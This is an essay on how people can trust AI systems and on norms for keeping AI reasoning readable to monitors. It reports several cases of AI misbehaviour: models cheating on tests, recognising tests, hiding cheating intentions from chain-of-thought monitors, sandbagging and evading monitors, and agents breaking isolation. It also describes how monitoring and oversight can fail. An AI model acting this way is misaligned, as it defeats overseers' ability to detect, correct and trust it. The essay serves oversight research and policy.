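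Trust in Baier's sense goes to the people and organisations around the system. The bank trusts the developer to report known faults, and the loan applicant trusts the bank to check for a postcode effect and act on what it finds. The developer or the bank could betray that trust, or let the other party down through carelessness. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier allowed for both, although later philosophers have mostly written about betrayal.

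Baier also argued that trust usually concerns some particular thing. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, even with kind intentions, because the parents trusted the babysitter only to look after the child. An AI agent has the same fault if it rewrites a bank's lending rules when its task was to check an income. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, gives the example of trusting a family doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack. Similarly, a bank might rely on a model to copy figures from payslips but not to decide who deserves an exception.

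O'Neill argues in her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", not simply more trust. People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. Widespread use of a system also doesn't show that people have placed their trust well. O'Neill observes that when people have no alternative, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. A loan applicant, for example, may face the same model at every bank.

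### Checking the result

O'Neill also says that people who have a proof do not need to trust. Some answers come with a proof, which can take far less work to check than to find.

Suppose a model whose reasoning is entirely hidden answers that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, and adds the equation 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071. A reader can check three things:

- 21 divides both numbers, because 1071 = 51 × 21 and 462 = 22 × 21.
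- The equation is correct, because 3,234 − 3,213 = 21.
- Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides the right-hand side of the equation, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21.

An answer that passes this check is right even if the model guessed it. Euclid's method takes about 200 divisions to find the greatest common divisor of two 100-digit numbers, but the check still takes only two divisions, two multiplications and a subtraction.

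Proof assistants such as Lean extend the idea to most of mathematics. Someone writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Auditing that search would be an enormous job, but nobody has to do it to accept the result, because a computer has checked the proof. In November, an AI system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that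 human experts have also understood it.

The kernel checks a proof only against the statement that someone typed in. A proof that 7 divides both 1071 and 462 would pass, but it would not show that 7 is their greatest common divisor. In advanced mathematics, the intended statement and the formal one can differ by a single condition. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it. Whether this can happen without an outside force is a different question, for which Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof in November, according to Terence Tao's account that month. A computer can check both proofs, but a person has to judge which statement was wanted. That person has to read the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, since Lean allows users to add axioms. This is usually far less text than the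 proof, and less still than the search.

A valid proof is also no evidence of how the agents behaved while looking for it. They could have broken into another company's computers and still found a correct proof.

Outside mathematics, checks are usually weaker. In software, for example, a program can pass its tests without doing its job. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, this time with written reasoning allowed. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. The test results were of little use until someone had examined how the model got them.

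Many decisions cannot be checked at the time someone has to make them. A bank finds out over five years whether a borrower repays a five-year loan, and if it refuses the loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Even if the bank knew exactly who would repay, that would not settle whether it had used an applicant's postcode fairly.

### Judging by the record

Where nobody can check each answer, the bank can ask how often the system has been right. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed this idea for computer simulations, whose calculations are too long for any person to follow. They call their view computational reliabilism. It adapts process reliabilism, a theory in philosophy on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A scientist can then gain knowledge from a simulation without surveying its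 steps, provided there are good reasons to consider it reliable. Durán and Formanek give four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match known cases
- robustness analysis, which means checking whether a result survives changes in the assumptions
- a history of successes and failures
- the knowledge of experts in the field

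They thought that much of this could extend to other uses of computers if suitable methods exist. Some do exist for the bank's model. The bank can compare the model's decisions with known cases, and it can run altered applications, which is a kind of robustness analysis. But verification transfers badly. Engineers can compare a weather simulation with the equations they meant to program, but nobody wrote down the rule a language model uses to assess a loan.

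The ethicist Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies moods. London argued that careful testing can justify using such treatments. Insisting that medical AI explain itself at the expense of accuracy could harm patients, especially since medicine's own causal explanations are often incomplete or wrong.

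How much a clean record supports depends on its length. If a system fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If it makes 100,000 decisions a year, it could still have almost 100 failures. The bank would need about three million cases without a failure to be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, so a track record is weak evidence that a system is safe from rare disasters.

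The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they recognise only three quarters of failures, 3,000 apparently clean cases support a limit of only 1 in 750. A reviewer who checks only income and debt might never notice that postcode affects the decisions, and would then record thousands of affected decisions as clean.

A track record is also useful only if future cases resemble past ones. A record from years of low unemployment is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a recession, when many applicants will have irregular incomes. The record has to start again when the model is updated or its instructions change substantially. So a track record works best for frequent, similar decisions whose results soon become known, such as reading payslips with a fixed version of a model.

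The other assumption is that the system behaves in use as it did in the tests. London's comparison with medicine fails here, because a drug does not act differently in a trial. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR also said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

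An invented example shows why a clean record could have this effect. Before testing a model, an auditor thinks there is a 70% chance that it behaves well, a 25% chance that it misbehaves openly, and a 5% chance that it misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test. Suppose that the model can recognise every test, and that an openly misbehaving model would almost certainly fail at least one.

| The model | Before testing | After 3,000 clean tests |
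|---|---|---|
| Behaves well | 70% | 93% |
| Misbehaves openly | 25% | Almost 0% |
| Misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test | 5% | 7% |

The auditor has good reason to be more confident overall, but concealed misbehaviour has also become slightly more likely. Another 3,000 clean tests would not change either figure, because both remaining kinds of model pass them. The auditor needs different evidence, such as a thoroughly checked sample of real decisions. METR considers it impossible to rule out learned evasion with ordinary pre-release tests, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

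### What outside inspectors have seen

Few inspectors have seen a model's raw reasoning, but METR has seen it from several developers. In August 2025 it published an evaluation of GPT-5 that drew on the model's reasoning. Sato, replying for METR on the forum LessWrong, said the public version omitted some longer extracts from that reasoning, but that this had not affected METR's conclusions.

The broadest outside assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust.

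The companies had no right to approve that report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left the exercise without the public learning of it. Each company could also redact its private information. METR acknowledged that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected its decisions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

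Three months later, METR accepted stricter terms to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the raw chain of thought through its API, but its legal and communications staff had to approve the published post. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. OpenAI could still legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

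A later agreement with Anthropic let METR tell readers how much evidence was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could help competitors. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that they cannot check much of the argument and have to trust METR on that part.

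One reason to trust METR's reviews is that it has disagreed with developers in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a private version of the company's August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For the company's February report, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the report in line with the update. These reviews go back to October 2025, when METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts and on answers to METR's follow-up questions.

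METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and let it use their models for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Of the 15 model evaluations listed there, METR did 12 in partnership with developers. The other three were of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that do not hide their models' reasoning. Inspectors of the leading closed models need the developer's cooperation to see the raw reasoning.

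Government institutes depend less on good relations with developers, but they may not get much time. The UK's AISI tests leading models before release, and the December 2026 findings by Taylor and colleagues came from that work. Yet Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. OpenAI showed the US government its plans and its models' capabilities before launching GPT-5.6. It then limited the initial release at the government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Few private inspectors could obtain that kind of cooperation, although a preview of what a model can do may not show how it reasons.

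The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models sets more definite expectations. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign commit to giving outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. The access can include activations and chains of thought where appropriate, and the code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. A company can do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. ALLAI's (2025) analysis of the code also mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of a suitable safety measure.

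The code defines "appropriate" as best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues proposed a level of access to match each:

| Term in the code | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Questions and answers, sometimes with chains of thought | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| State of the art | Some internal data, such as certain activations or token probabilities | Substantial | A large gain in ability |
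| More innovative | All activations, and permission to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

An inspector with the lowest level of access could not examine latent reasoning, and might not see the chain of thought either. Deeper access increases the risk that trade secrets will leak. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage this risk with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and secure rooms for reading documents.

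Inspection can support trust only in a developer that deserves it. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* makes this point about audits in general, which are useful because they can reveal whether someone is trustworthy. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents in which the model cheated or concealed misbehaviour, and METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also catch and report something worse. METR would have had less reason for confidence in a developer that reported no incidents.

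Inspections can also distort what they measure. O'Neill warned that schools judged on exam results have a reason to choose the exam board with the easiest papers. A developer whose release date depends on passing a fixed set of tests has a similar reason to train for those tests.

### Limiting what the system may do

The bank can also limit the harm from a bad decision. It can give the model access only to the data a task requires, prefer reversible actions, and require a person's approval for irreversible ones.

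Suppose the model decides 10,000 applications a month, and its record supports a rate of wrongful approvals below 1 in 1,000. The bank should expect fewer than 10 wrongful approvals a month. If the model can approve loans of up to €5,000 on its own, the expected monthly loss is below €50,000, even if none of those borrowers repays anything. With a limit of €50,000 per loan, the expected loss could be as high as €500,000. A monthly average does not cover a fault that affects every application at once, so the bank also needs a limit on how much the model can lend in a day.

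These limits protect the bank's money but do nothing for an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses. To protect her, the bank would have to restrict the model's power to refuse loans, for example by letting it approve applications but leaving every refusal to a loan officer. The officer would need enough time to judge the application, preferably before seeing the model's recommendation. Otherwise the officer may just agree with the model, which would then in effect be making the decision.

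Limits on what a model can do work only if something other than the model enforces them. OpenAI intended the agents in the Hugging Face incident to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate. Limits also make a system less useful, so a long run without trouble creates pressure to relax them. But thousands of sound decisions on loans of €5,000 are weak evidence that the system will decide well on loans of €50,000, because the applicants and the reasons for default may be quite different.

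### Combining the grounds

An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, recommends monitoring written reasoning as one layer of safeguards among several, because this monitoring will miss harms that don't require complex reasoning. Adding layers helps most when the layers fail for different reasons.

Suppose the bank has three safeguards: an automatic check of each decision against its rules, a monitor whose accuracy outside inspectors have confirmed, and a loan officer's approval before any money moves. A harmful decision gets past the check 10% of the time, past the monitor 20% of the time and past the officer 10% of the time. If these failures are independent, the share of harmful decisions that get past all three is

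0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

If the record also shows that the model makes harmful decisions in fewer than 1 case in 1,000, fewer than 1 case in 500,000 should end in harm.

Now suppose that all three safeguards miss the same 5% of harmful decisions. Each safeguard can still have the same failure rate as before, but at least 1 harmful decision in 20 now gets through, 25 times as many. The limit rises to at least 1 case in 20,000. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the difference, so the bank has to test them together on the same cases.

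Some causes can undermine several of the grounds at once:

| Common cause | Checking results | Track record | Outside inspection | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises tests | Little effect if the bank checks every real result | Misleading if it comes from tests | Misleading if inspectors mainly run tests | Little effect |
| The developer withholds information | Little effect if the bank runs the check | Misleading if the developer keeps the record | Inspectors may miss the problem | Weaker if the developer enforces them |
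| Nobody has thought of the harm | Harmful results pass | Harmful cases count as clean | Inspectors do not look for it | The system is allowed to cause it |

The postcode effect could fall under the last of these. The automatic check compares repayments with income, the record counts defaults, the inspectors look for sabotage, and the model's permissions don't prevent it from treating two districts differently. A bank could have all four grounds for trust and still miss the problem until an applicant complained or someone tested the model with altered applications.

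Safeguards that use similar models may make the same mistakes. METR's AI analysts, for example, ran on the same model as some of the agents they investigated after the Hugging Face incident. Using a monitor from another developer should help, although models trained on much the same text may still share some errors.

If reasoning gradually became less readable, both the monitor and the inspectors would be less effective, because both use the text. UK AISI concluded in May 2026 that the basis of current oversight was likely to weaken and that newer methods were not yet mature enough to compensate. Proof checkers, spending limits and the bank's own tests with altered applications do not depend on readable reasoning.

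Adding inspectors does not remove the need for trust, since someone would have to check them too, and O'Neill sees no complete answer to this old problem. The bank can at least avoid depending on one company for everything by keeping its own record of decisions, running its own tests and enforcing its limits in software that the model's developer does not control.

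## Norms and rules for keeping reasoning readable

Monitors and inspectors can use a model's written reasoning only while developers keep it readable. Researchers and companies have proposed that developers avoid grading the reasoning during training, report designs that let a model do more reasoning without writing it down, and publish tests of how well a monitor can follow the model. These norms are voluntary. In September 2026, a news report about the design of GPT-6 Astra started a public dispute over whether OpenAI had broken one of them and what that norm was.

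### Leaving the reasoning out of the reward

The best-supported norm is that, during reinforcement learning, developers should reward a model for good results but neither reward nor penalise the reasoning it writes before reaching them.

This is because such a penalty applies to the text of the reasoning, not to the behaviour it describes. Suppose a coding model earns one point when its program passes the tests. A grader also reads the model's reasoning and removes the point if the reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as returning the expected values without computing them. An honest attempt passes the tests 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes.

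| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut and does not mention it | 1 | 1 |

When training doesn't penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, it favours shortcuts whether or not the model mentions them. Adding that penalty makes an honest attempt earn more reward than an admitted shortcut, so cheating may decline at first. But unmentioned shortcuts earn the most, and once the model has tried a few, training makes them more common.

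In the 2025 OpenAI paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues penalised a model when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. Light pressure improved the model's behaviour, but under heavier pressure it learned to hide the intention and still cheated at a significant rate.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends an industry-wide norm that developers should, "all else equal", prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". The norm is qualified because it discourages process supervision, in which a developer grades the steps of a model's reasoning. Process supervision might make models safer, and the Forum accepts that future research could favour it even if it makes models harder to monitor.

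A strict version of the norm could also rule out training that keeps reasoning readable. Without such training, some models drift into phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy", an example from *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*. The post adds that DeepSeek apparently worked hard to make its R1 model's reasoning more readable. Rewarding plain language would help, but it would also mean rewarding what the model writes in its reasoning, so the norm needs to specify whether this is allowed. The post also mentions the option of paraphrasing the model's reasoning back to it during training so that it does not learn to rely on private phrases.

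A developer who keeps graders away from a model's reasoning may still end up with reasoning that hides what a monitor needs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) found that training on outputs alone can have this effect, and identified two causes. A model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start to write harmless-looking reasoning too. Harmless-looking reasoning also makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, because the answer follows from the reasoning, so rewarding the answer reinforces that reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists these indirect effects as a separate threat from direct pressure on the reasoning.

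### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The paper uses the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Cheng quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Over the course of training:

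- open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%
- features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheating had probably increased, since the signs of shortcuts rose by 26%, but a developer who looked only at the model's written reasoning would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half.

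| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, a monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts would have missed four times as many shortcuts at the end as at the start. It would still have caught most of them, because the number the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The model apparently kept mentioning its shortcuts but used fewer of the terms that Google counted.

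The penalty is the likely cause, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The model also took some shortcuts without mentioning them from the start, so training had examples of this to reinforce. Two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model, which trains for much longer.

Google could analyse this run because it had the records. An outsider with only the finished model would struggle to notice such a mistake, because reasoning that admits no misbehaviour can come from good behaviour or from training that removed the admissions. An auditor checking for a breach should ask which graders the developer used in each run and what text each grader received. The auditor can also take saved programs from the beginning and end of training, identify the shortcuts from the code alone, and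 count how many the reasoning mentions. If the share left unmentioned grows, the reasoning has become less informative, though the cause could be the indirect effect that Drori and colleagues found.

### Reading without grading

Under this norm, the developer can still read the reasoning and use it to stop a dangerous action, investigate an incident or repair a faulty test, as long as it does not use the text to compute the reward. The argument for this norm is that if training does not penalize a model for writing down its plans to cheat, it does not teach the model to stop writing them down.

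The Frontier Model Forum applies this argument to public disclosure. It does not recommend that developers publish raw reasoning, because outside pressure might lead them to sanitise it. But secrecy also benefits the companies commercially. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, explains that hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder to distil the model, that is, to train a smaller model on its outputs. The US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of copying models this way, including their reasoning steps. The Forum is not neutral, since its founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all withhold their models' reasoning from customers.

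Both motives can be real, but the fear of publicity does not apply to an auditor bound to confidentiality. Copying a model through distillation requires a large amount of its reasoning, so the threat of copying is a poor reason to deny a court the reasoning behind a single refused loan.

### Reporting depth before training

Leaving the reasoning ungraded does little good if the model's design lets it do long reasoning outside the chain of thought. The Forum therefore recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer designs that need a chain of thought for long sequential reasoning, at least until other tools give as much insight.

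Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the first report about Astra's design, would let outsiders see whether companies do this. Companies would regularly report opaque serial depth, the length of a model's longest unreadable chain of computation. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only for research, so that scientists could study a new design while it is still easy to abandon.

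Sheffield and colleagues consider depth easier to use than monitorability tests in deciding which models to train, because companies can calculate it before training. Monitorability tests need a finished model, and by then the company has a product to sell, so acting on a bad result is much more expensive.

Companies that report depth reveal some trade secrets, but Redwood Research thinks the public interest justifies this. It also thinks an outside evaluator could verify the figures without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. But interviews may miss what employees don't know or won't disclose.

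A behavioural test could serve as a cross-check. Suppose that in past models, each two-point gain in overall ability came with a one-point gain in solving problems without written steps. If a new design gains six points on both, its gain without written steps is three points larger than expected, and the evaluator should investigate why.

Depth also misses some changes that matter for oversight:

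- **Communication between agents.** Agents that share parts of their internal memory might exchange unreadable information while adding little depth. Redwood would have companies disclose whether their agents communicate or store memories as activations.
- **Learning from a deeper model.** A model with low depth could acquire skills from a high-depth model that it could not have learned alone, or under human observation. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies disclose any such training.
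- **Discarded text.** Kahn describes Prefix Sliding, a method that keeps the prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning but drops much of what came between. A developer could still save each token as the model writes it, so an auditor should ask what the developer keeps.

### Publishing how well a monitor works

The Forum also wants developers to agree on standard tests of monitorability, report the results in a new model's documentation, and use them in design decisions. For example, a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

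*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for developers to disclose. Naturalness and faithfulness describe the reasoning text, detection describes how well monitoring works, and uplift describes how much the reasoning contributes to monitoring. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

OpenAI did publish unflattering results for Astra. It reported that the model, when testers told it to, could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing and could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. The company called for auditing methods that do not depend on the chain of thought, and it released the model the same day. The published results gave critics evidence to cite, but the Forum's brief sets no minimum score for release, so nobody could say that Astra had failed.

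A company can also publish misleading results by choosing easy tests or a favourable monitor. Outsiders can run the tests released by Guan and colleagues on open-weight models, but to repeat them on a hosted model they need its raw reasoning. Redwood therefore wants companies to show outside experts the unredacted results about every six months and let them run their own experiments. One of its suggestions is to start from actual misbehaviour and look for the largest planning step the model never wrote down.

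### The dispute over Astra

The dispute began on 1 September 2026, when *The Information* reported that Astra used looping. Accounts of OpenAI's response differ. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning readable. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the story and said it had not intended Astra to write out its reasoning less often.

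OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defended the company by saying that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to such changes in architecture. He also wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", as quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). If competitors believed that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning, they might feel free to do the same.

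The critics feared the same race but thought OpenAI had started it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Hashim explains that, on this view, no company should weaken monitoring even slightly to improve performance, because the norm's value lies in having no exceptions. Several experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra than about companies that might follow OpenAI's example and go further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators had needed the agents' written reasoning to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

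Others thought a small step mattered little. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, argued that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning. It may reduce the number of tokens a model needs, but so does making the model larger, as OpenAI did between GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, took a position in between. *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI's Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts* reports that he did not know whether Astra itself was much harder to monitor, but was concerned that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively.

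The written norms do not settle the argument. Pachocki, Shlegeris and Daniel Kokotajlo, another critic, all co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which has roughly forty authors. The Next Web (2026) points out that both sides had therefore agreed beforehand on what should happen next, but they had agreed only that developers should consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The Forum's later brief recommends only a preference. Adler's red line was an expectation, so OpenAI could cross it without breaking any written promise.

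As Raschka's comparison shows, a rule against every increase in depth would also forbid ordinary larger models with more layers, while a rule against looping alone would let a company get the same depth by adding layers. A ceiling on depth avoids both problems, provided it is set relative to a fixed baseline. If each release could instead have twice the depth of the one before, the 60-layer model from the earlier examples would go from a depth of 5,160 to 165,120 in five releases. That is nearly ten times the depth of the deepest open-weight model that Sheffield and colleagues found among those that write out their reasoning. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 could be the basis for a fixed ceiling, but OpenAI has not promised to stay within such a limit.

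A limit on depth might still not have prevented the change in Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI attributes the decline to the model's greater ability, not its architecture. If OpenAI is right, a norm about architecture would at most slow the decline.

It therefore makes sense to combine limits on design with measured results. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (neuralese is a nickname for reasoning in activations), one contributor argues that tests of monitorability alone would lead people to overestimate safety. A commitment on architecture would take some pressure off the tests and give researchers more time to develop tools for reading activations. Kokotajlo likewise urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, which he said would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had been discussing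 possible standards with outside organisations.

### Why competition makes promises hard to keep

Even a well-written norm may fail if developers benefit from breaking it. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a coordination problem in which every developer might prefer that all of them keep reasoning readable, but none wants to be the only one at a disadvantage for doing so. The invented figures below show the yearly benefit to one of two competing companies.

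| This company | If its competitor keeps reasoning readable | If its competitor switches |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps reasoning readable | 10 | 5 |
| Switches to hidden reasoning | 12 | 8 |

Whatever the competitor does, the company gains by switching. Both therefore switch and get 8 each, although they could have had 10.

Now suppose a company caught switching loses 7. If its competitor keeps the promise, the company does worse by switching once the chance of getting caught exceeds 2 in 7, or about 29%. If the competitor has already switched, that threshold rises to 3 in 7, or about 43%. Verification therefore has to be better when companies distrust each other, which is also when they are least likely to open their records.

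The size of the incentive depends on what Delaney and colleagues call the monitorability tax, the overall cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable. If the tax is small, bad publicity may be enough to make developers keep a voluntary promise. For looping, the tax could be large. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so a company that avoided looping altogether would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. How much more it would need if it avoided only the deepest designs is unknown.

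Other pressures make cooperation even harder. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe how competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump hindered a coordinated slowdown that the heads of several AI companies had called for. Keeping reasoning readable is a more modest aim, but a company would still have to give up some of the advantages it would lose in a slowdown, and a competitor in another country might not join in.

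### What governments ask for

Delaney and colleagues consider national laws and international agreements, each with ways to verify compliance, for cases where keeping reasoning readable carries a higher tax. They recommend that governments develop these verification methods now, before anyone knows whether such rules will be necessary.

The United States has so far chosen voluntary commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan that relies on independent audits and strong internal controls. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies would hire outside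 safety auditors by the end of the month and that standards for the controls were due in January.

If those standards cover depth, training records and access to raw reasoning, auditors could use them to find breaches of the norms. Otherwise, a company could pass its audit while its models become steadily harder to monitor.

European rules do not ensure that reasoning stays readable. A company can satisfy the rights to an explanation without anyone reading a model's reasoning. The voluntary code of practice offers evaluators access, but this is of little use if the reasoning leaves out what matters. Both Redwood and Delaney and colleagues treat rules for protecting readable reasoning as something that companies and governments have yet to create.

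A law that banned unreadable reasoning would need a threshold, and nobody yet knows where to put it. Lawmakers could ban ordinary larger models by setting it too low, or permit what the critics of Astra fear by setting it too high. They could instead require developers to disclose depth before training, keep records of what each grader read and let inspectors test the raw reasoning. These rules would need no threshold, and they would produce the evidence lawmakers need to choose one.
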